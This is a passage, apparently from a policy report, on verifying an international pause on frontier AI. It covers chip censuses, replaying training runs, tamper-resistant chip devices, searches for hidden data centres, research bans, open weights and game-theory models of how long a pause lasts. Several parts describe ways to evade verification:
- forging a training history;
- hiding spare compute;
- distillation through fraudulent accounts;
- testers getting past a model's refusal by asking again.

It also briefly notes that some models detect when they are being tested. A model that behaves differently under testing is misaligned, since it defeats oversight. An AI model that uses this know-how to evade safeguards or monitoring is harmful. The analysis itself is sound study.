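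These figures are a worst case. Some missing chips will be broken or sitting in a warehouse, and the rest are useful for one big training run only if somebody can connect them. But the stakes would be high if a single owner held many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

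Outside estimates are also too imprecise to serve as a treaty's starting point. ChinaTalk estimates China's chip stock from the demand for computing, assuming that 20% of the stock is running at any given moment, within a range of 10% to 30%. Changing the 20% figure by one percentage point moves the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Each side would need the other's declaration, and a way to check it, before agreeing to a starting point.

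### Checking a declared training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what they were used for. During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in between. Inspectors pick a few pairs of consecutive copies at random. For each pair, they repeat the training from the earlier copy and check whether the result approximately matches the later one. The match is only approximate because chips introduce small random differences.

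A dishonest developer might invent a history that passes this test. To make forgery harder, the rules could require the starting weights and data order to be random, so that the developer couldn't choose them to fit a false history. Inspectors could also test whether each saved copy has memorised its most recent training data best, as happens in real training. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful, but researchers have tested them only in limited experiments, and a forgery may still get past them. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model keeps producing new data as it learns, which is now an important part of training models to reason.

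A genuine training history doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors also have to compare the declared work with the time available:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's top speed per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in use, and it ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and declares a single run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors assume a utilisation of 40%, the run accounts for all the hours. But if the developer has reached 50% without disclosing it, the run took only 17.3 million chip-hours, and the remaining 4.3 million were enough for another 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is nearly eight times MIRI's ceiling, though less than 1% of a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

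Inspectors could assume a higher utilisation to be safe, but an honest developer with inefficient software would then have chip hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency. Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether each chip's pattern of electricity use matches the declared work.

All this requires inspectors to use a company's weights, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that the two sides control jointly. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the building, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave and let very little information out, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Somebody could still take a bribe, as at any data centre. Scher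 and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and they may be the hardest part to negotiate, because the protection of every other secret depends on them.

### Six layers of evidence

Re-running and time accounting are part of a larger set of verification methods. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts of the inspectors' task, so one layer might catch a violation that another missed. They describe readiness mostly in words, so the table's figures, in years from the start of a serious effort, come from Scher and Thiergart.

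| Layer | What it observes | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that a chip processes | Work on chips whose security the owner has broken | Basic versions exist; at least two years for chips that can securely report even their location |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips or servers | Encrypted data, and work that stays within one server | Analysis unsolved; the best versions need redesigned hardware |
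| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Electricity use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Jobs small enough to fit within the margin of error | Could go on existing chips, but the analysis needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Close to ready |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People who lie well | Close to ready |
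| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages can reveal | Well-guarded secrets | Already in use |

Features inside the chip would give the clearest view, because they can read its code and data directly. Several chip designers already offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing it to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. The pilot showed that the procedure can work between willing partners, but it didn't test whether the chips would withstand a hostile government that owned them. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies.

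Network taps don't rely on the AI chip's own security, but they produce too much data to keep. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to store samples or process the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to use such samples to establish that a cluster ran only the declared program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at a leading machine learning conference, proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of between individual chips. This would need far fewer devices and no processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to check the recordings against the declaration, and the method doesn't address undeclared chips.

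Sensors can be simple, but precise measurement might require one for each chip, or millions in total. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error. Verification would also require the re-running test, since electricity use alone can't prove that a declared run was genuine.

The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on its Gemini models named 1,254. Any of these contributors could become a whistleblower, as could the people who build and supply data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by having all relevant employees make regular short visits to an office controlled by the inspectors, so that a visit doesn't reveal who has reported something. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what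 a laboratory is doing.

Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's consent to gather evidence, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But other governments can't easily check what an agency claims to have found. A third country might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other, which is reasonable as long as the two don't cheat together.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

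A hardware-enabled guarantee would use a small device to do much of the inspectors' work. In the most developed design, called FlexHEG, a secure processor sits next to the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure protects both. The processor can take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared training run, and control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. It then signs a short statement of the result with a secret key that never leaves the device. Inspectors learn whether the chip complied with the rule without seeing the weights or data.

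A stricter version would stop the chip from doing forbidden work, or shut it down unless somebody renewed its licence. Governments might fear that whoever issued the licences could switch off their data centres in a crisis. The usual proposed safeguard is to require several parties' approval before anyone can disable a chip. Another option is to let inspectors see every licence but not refuse any.

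The enclosure is the least certain part. It should disable the chip when someone tries to open it, but Aarne and Petrie note that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography, and they don't expect the first versions to be perfectly tamper-proof. So they would add random inspections, cameras, and logs of when each device was switched off. A weak enclosure matters more for preventing model theft than for enforcing a cap on training, because defeating one device may be enough to steal a powerful model, while breaking the cap requires defeating many.

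Buyers would also have to trust the device's maker. Many people have suspected America's National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design process in which each side must justify every choice. If the two sides can't work together, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors produced the same output. The two sides would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps made of several layers from different suppliers.

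Even a sound design is no protection if a factory makes it badly on purpose, so inspectors would take some finished devices apart. If they examine a random share p of all devices, and n devices are faulty, the chance that their sample includes at least one faulty device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in a thousand, which gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 faulty devices. In the earlier example, this rate would almost certainly catch the 79,000 devices needed to break a ceiling of 10²⁷ in a year, but would have only an 8% chance of catching the 79 needed to break MIRI's ceiling. These figures assume that the examiners recognise every faulty device they examine.

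Older chips could be either fitted with an add-on device or replaced. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing the device would take one to two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips another year. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Aarne and Petrie use security costs of 5% to 10% of a chip's price as an illustration, which would be $6 billion to $12 billion for the same four million chips. That looks affordable compared with what companies spend on data centres, but devices can be fitted only to chips that can be located.

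Funders have spent very little on the problem. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more broadly. With so little money, development could easily take longer than two or three years.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments in a hurry wouldn't have to wait for all this technology. Most of it needs years of research, but physical access can often replace it. Inspectors can count chips, watch them with cameras, and insist that the owner switch off any group of chips if they can't tell what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors could cut the power to a whole site as a last resort.

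A less drastic method would limit the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. It could still answer customers' written questions, since text needs little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The method would work much better for a high limit on training compute than for a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, which already exceeds MIRI's limit.

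Relying on access is a problem because the methods available soonest are also the most intrusive, and Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse intrusive inspection. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, so disclosing the location of data centres may be acceptable. But a government that would accept a sealed device in three years might still refuse a resident inspector today. Funding the research before negotiations begin would give both governments more options.

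### Searching for undeclared sites

The last step is to look for undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail here first. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At a site with 1,000, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

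A small test of automated satellite searches supports this. In 2025 Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the test and missed all four below. The result shows that large sites are detectable, but it does not establish the minimum detectable size, because the test included only four smaller sites and intelligence agencies may do considerably better than one researcher with public images.

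Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw roughly the same power day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. A data centre with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as one mid-size commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that searchers can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 79,000 chips needed to break a ceiling of 10²⁷ in a year fall within this range. An owner might also split a training run across several smaller sites, since developers are getting better at training one model in separate buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and treating the search for secret buildings as a backup. The first census is especially important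 under this approach, because once inspectors track every new chip, a secret site can use only chips that the census missed or that somebody later diverted.

Searching will also become harder each year. MIRI's drafters estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls to a third annually. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two years to keep out the same abilities. Someone could then exceed it in a year with about 8,800 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than satellites can reliably find. Better chips would make the site smaller still. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely, and see its purpose as giving governments time to understand new systems and prepare defences. They suggest that governments could gain more time by restricting chip manufacturing and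 perhaps also the expensive experiments that make algorithms more efficient.

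## Engineering studies: checking research and the spread of models

Even a complete register of chips would not keep AI capabilities at a fixed level. Better algorithms, copied weights and distillation can raise or spread those capabilities without a new data centre, so cameras and power meters would mostly fail to detect these changes.

### How quickly a ceiling loses its effect

MIRI's drafters assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly improvement at two to six times, citing a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times, based on the cost of running models rather than training them. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but the paper calls this method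 "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, offers a best guess of ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Its author adds that the guess might change from day to day.

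The choice of rate matters a great deal for MIRI's limits of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run and 16 undeclared chips.

| Yearly improvement | Ceiling needed after two years to keep out what 10²⁴ kept out at first | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²³ | 4 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 10²² | 14 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8 months |

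If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, then after two years a training run too small to require reporting under MIRI's draft agreement could produce a model that the draft was meant to forbid.

These rates come from an industry without limits, and a halt would probably slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from using a few old inventions at ever larger scale, in which case a cap on scale would also slow algorithmic progress. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

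Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would complicate a research ban, which would have to cover filtering and writing data as well as inventing training methods.

### What inspectors would look for

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. It uses MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher helped write, as its example. A ban would likely cover the kinds of work that the treaty restricts, perhaps including the design of better AI chips, but the paper leaves open exactly where governments should draw the line. That gap matters because an inspector reading code needs a definition to compare it with.

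Research is hard to detect because it needs little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on more chips, which inspectors could find more easily. Few people have the necessary skills, and most of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

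The table shows some of his methods, with the precedents he gives and the main weakness of each.

| Method | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator has paid over $2 billion since 2010 | Depends on someone in the project coming forward |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Reach only organisations that inspectors know about |
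| Searches at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at any site | No member has ever used this right |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and NSA require them for staff | Scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening |
| Review of code by AI | Tools that look for bugs | Developers might trick the AI or keep code from it |
| Signed statements from several employees | American executives must certify financial reports | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
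| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | None given | Cannot reach secret models, and some models detect that they are being tested |
| Letting chips run only approved models | Copy protection for films and software | Copy protection has a poor record |

Scher ranks the methods by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, and gives no level of confidence for any single one. He is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated review to work best inside known companies.

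One of the more promising methods is to have inspectors review the code of every declared training run and reject any new technique relevant to frontier AI. They wouldn't need to find the research itself, because someone who discovers a better algorithm on a small secret cluster will want a large data centre to exploit it, and inspectors will be watching most of those. A cheat would have trouble using the discovery at scale without a large secret site as well, so the method depends on a fairly complete census of chips.

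### When AI systems can do the research

Interviews and whistleblowers will reveal less as AI takes over the research. Scher thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time an agreement enters into force.

Scher's first line of defence is to prevent anyone from building such systems. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The second line is to stop capable systems from spreading, through better security at AI companies and rules against publishing weights. He doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state.

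If both fail, inspectors could still restrict monitored chips to approved models and use software to screen users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so this gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor nearly all chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Anyone breaking an agreement now needs both experts and chips, but would need only chips once AI can do the experts' work. If such systems already exist when governments sign, it will be too late to prevent their development by checking research, and if their weights are public, it will also be too late to stop them from spreading.

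### Ideas, weights and access

A transfer limit could cover algorithmic knowledge, model weights or the use of a running model, and each leaves different traces.

A government can read its researchers' papers, review them before publication and see who changes employer, but it can't listen to every conversation, and a valuable algorithmic secret may be small enough to explain in one. Rivals can sometimes reproduce a result knowing only that it is possible. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several laboratories copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Scher expects secrecy to delay forbidden projects at first but not to give lasting assurance.

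Leaked ideas are less useful to a developer without enough chips. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. This is a reason to put more effort into tracking chips than into guarding ideas.

Publishing a model's weights is easy to observe, but stealing them is not, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or repair safeguards, and that users can often remove a model's training to refuse harmful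 requests. The institute's testers didn't need to remove that training from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. When it refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times until it complied.

How long a frontier ability stays out of public hands depends on the test:

- Averaged over many abilities, open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI put the gap at four months for the period from January to May 2026.
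- In hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. Epoch AI measured six to seven months in October 2026.
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. It suggests that developers of open models train towards the public tests, but warns that faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate the private gap.

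The LessWrong analysis also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, while AISI finds that it has narrowed for hacking. None of these figures predicts how soon open models will match the newest closed ones. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Still, a lag of three to ten months leaves little time for negotiation. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, and no chip register is likely to cover those cards.

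A company that provides access to a running model can see each request and close accounts, but it has difficulty telling a rival from a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and another government would need Anthropic's records to check the claim.

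Closing the accounts doesn't recover the answers they have already collected. Developers can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 using about four billion word fragments of its output, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. It estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Very small copies perform much worse than the original. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

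A simple ban on distillation would also prohibit an ordinary business practice, since companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. Inspectors would therefore have to determine whose outputs a developer used, and Scher says methods for proving which data a model was trained on aren't ready.

### What the checks would cost

Checking research requires watching researchers, and Scher's list of methods includes monitoring software on their work computers, secure offices without personal devices, and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by mistake. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes its restrictions as narrowly targeted but says they may eventually expand.

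The small amount of hardware involved gives defenders of scientific freedom a powerful argument. If half of the important innovations need fewer than eight H100s, an effective ban must reach university groups and perhaps hobbyists. Nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to, so cautious reviewers would also block harmless work. Supporters of a ban can reply that democracies already accept such limits. American law makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default, the government can suppress patent applications on security grounds, and ethics boards review experiments on people. Software could also do most of the reviewing and show humans only suspected violations. The existing limits are fair precedents for restricting research in principle, but machine learning is now part of many sciences, whereas bomb design is a narrow subject.

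In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'* reports that OpenAI signed too, but the NDTV column *The Great AI Rift* says it didn't. The White House also supports open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

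Commercial interests explain some of this, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, just as Anthropic earns money from closed ones. But open models do have real benefits. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* points out that a company can keep its data on its own machines and decide when the model changes. Some safety research, including work at AISI, requires access to weights. Network defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

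Critics accept many of these benefits but object to releasing models with dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from published information. Evidence of danger already exists in hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. One reason for caution about the most capable models is that governments can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary but can't undo a release. However, a government that has gained the power to license research may be slow to give it up.

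### Which promises could be checked

Governments could already check a promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level, because any violation would be public. By then, however, it would be too late to reverse. Governments could also place auditors in known laboratories, interview staff, and require companies to identify their customers and keep records of use. These measures should catch companies that break the rules carelessly or openly.

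Methods for checking several other promises still need development. Rival governments would want an AI code reviewer that neither could manipulate, and proof that it had seen all the code. They would also need reliable ways to show that declared chips ran only approved models and that training data didn't come from forbidden sources.

The parties would largely have to trust each other not to run a small secret research team, steal weights or pass on an idea privately. Informants and spies might expose a violation, but finding nothing wouldn't prove that a government had complied. This matters most if useful research requires only a few chips or a capable AI system, because the compute ceiling could then stop working before the other parties noticed.

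## Models of duration: how long restraint can last and how it should end

An agreement can become less safe even while every party keeps it. Gan shows why with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower. Both stop developing more capable AI but keep installing chips. The gap between their best AI systems stays the same, but a country that starts cheating in the second year of the pause has much more computing power than it had on the first day, so it can close that gap sooner. The detection window therefore shrinks every month. This window is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which discovery comes too late.

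### The shrinking detection window

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's. At first, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Because there is less left to learn as the follower gets closer, it would need 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that had stopped. Gan treats the window as ending when the follower catches up.

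In the example, compute doubles every six months, and doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute. The follower's own research could therefore run twice as fast after one year of pause and four times as fast after two. Learning from the leader doesn't speed up this way, so the window shrinks more slowly than compute grows, from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a violation would be too late after the first year, though they would have been in time at the start.

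### Enough monitoring, at a price both sides accept

Gan asks when both governments would join such a pause voluntarily and keep to it. The answer depends on these quantities:

- C is a government's payoff if both countries keep the pause.
- T is its payoff if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time.
- R is its payoff if both race.
- m is the average number of times a year that monitoring would expose a continuing violation.
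- w is the detection window in years.
- η is what each country pays per unit of m.

Gan assumes that T is greater than C, and C greater than R. A cheat gets through the whole window undetected with probability e^(−mw) and then receives T. Otherwise the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. Keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

But a government won't pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, so it also needs

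m ≤ (C − R)/η

As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter a cheat rises, while the amount that governments will pay for stays the same.

The numbers in this example are invented, not Gan's. Let R = 0, C = 1, T = 4 and η = 0.2. With a window of half a year, m must be at least ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8. The ceiling on m is 1/0.2 = 5, so the agreement is feasible. With a window of a quarter of a year, m must be at least about 5.5, which is above the ceiling, so the agreement fails.

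Gan uses C = 2.5, T = 3.2 and R = 1, with a monitoring cost that puts the ceiling at 0.67 exposures a year.

| Month of the pause | Detection window (months) | Exposures a year needed | Within the ceiling of 0.67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.53 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.80 | No |

The two limits meet when the window is 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Even before then, both would race if each expected the other to.

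At the start of the pause, the monitoring this model requires for deterrence would catch a cheat in time in only 32% of cases. That is enough to deter cheating because Gan assumes that successful cheating leaves a country only slightly better off than cooperating. A government that expects a breakout to end in disaster would want a much better chance of catching it in time. To hold the cheat's chance of success to 10%, monitoring would have to expose a violation 2.3 times a year on average, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

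The threat to restart also has to be believable. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race. When Gan instead uses the risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this and isn't deterred. After six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from a race is only 28%, the governments gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts a few days. A shared fear of AI therefore helps an agreement only up to a point, because a government that is frightened enough won't carry out the threat that deters its rival.

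### Which assumptions move the date

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
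| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
| The leader would gain 60% of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |

Agreements between near-equals allow the shortest periods of restraint. This complicates the claim that arms control works only between equals, at least for technologies where the follower can catch up within months.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins something important merely by passing the frozen leader. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

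Gan's paper is in part a test for Plan A's five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. It concludes that the cost of monitoring, the speed of response and safety commitments decide whether time runs out first. The closest case that Gan calculates is a six-year pause in a world where AI development at full speed takes twice as long as in the main example. Cooperation still holds only until month 19.1, or month 27.8 if the follower matches the leader's safety research. One of the paper's formulas gives a rough idea of how far the window could shrink in five years. For two equally capable countries, the window d months into a pause is

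(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research speed and Δ is the lead, in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, that would be decisive. With Δ = 12 and Gan's rate of compute growth, the window falls from 12 months to about 16 days by the end of the fifth year.

But Plan A projects much slower compute growth by then. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research group that supports much of the plan, quotes a rate of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034. At the middle of that range, compute doubles about every 18 months. The same formula then gives a window that falls below Gan's critical 6.9 months in month 31 and shrinks to four months by the end of the pause. Monitoring would have to become considerably cheaper for the deal to last the remaining two and a half years. Even this may be optimistic,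 because Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts. Gan assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast at that level as at the level where the model's pause begins.

A shorter pause might provide most of the benefit. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a one-year mutual pause, 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. A fourth year reduces it only to 1.5%. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, a two-year pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

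### What happens if a pause breaks down

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that Plan A's deal would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, or 28% over a five-year pause. The shrinking window suggests that the later years would be more dangerous.

If restraint broke down, the resulting race would also be more dangerous than the one it had replaced, because the chips installed in the meantime would still be there. Forethought calls them dry tinder. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year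 in 2030 might then take two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040. A defector could also immediately use algorithms that companies had published but the consortium had considered too dangerous to use.

These speeds are probably too high. Under Gan's assumption about research, a hundredfold increase in compute would increase speed tenfold, not 25-fold. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a commenter objected that compute isn't the only input and that some steps take time no matter how many chips a developer has.

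Faster progress after a pause isn't necessarily worse, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), also by Gan, points out that a developer with more compute spends less time at each dangerous level. In that model, a pause that starts before month 12.8 reduces total risk even if no one learns anything about safety during it. This result depends on danger rising in proportion to speed. If danger rises faster, the rush after a pause could add risk.

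How much the added danger of a failed pause matters also depends on the risk of continuing without one. Forethought accepts that someone who thinks the present race is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little by taking on that danger. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the pause could do more harm than good. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can use up political will and a country's lead, although its author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

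Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new data centres to prevent a breakdown. Forethought mainly worries that a government would choose not to do so. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could join the race and keep them. Destruction would weaken China's position, because each country would still have its older chips in storage, and China's compute would drop from about half of America's to a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As in Gan's model, the threat may not be believable because carrying it out would hurt the punisher too much. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the punishment without human approval. This would prevent a government from hesitating,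 but no person would be able to catch a false alarm before the attack.

Forethought leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments freeze the building of chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Governments could still add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap valuable chips already in use. However, better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought also concedes that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small, efficient ones without it.

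*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, proposes that parties hold AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two or three years to reach dangerous abilities. They would tighten the rules whenever better algorithms shortened that time. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Limiting AI by breakout time directly addresses the shrinking window, but estimates of that time are much less reliable for AI than for uranium enrichment. The author wants a target of three years partly because the true figure might turn out to be one year. The author also thinks that fully automated AI research is only one or two years away, so developers would have to destroy the weights of their newest models to meet the target. A government would find that much harder to accept than a freeze.

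### Conditions for ending the limits

If restraint gets harder to maintain each year, the parties need to know what they are waiting for. Finke considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries, and asks what should allow them to raise it. None of the earlier treaties he surveys ends when the parties reach a stated goal. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early.

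Finke rates seven possible conditions by four criteria, described here from most to least important in his view. Accuracy means the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it. Sovereignty means a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, and precedent means something similar has worked before.

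| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits have no planned end | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
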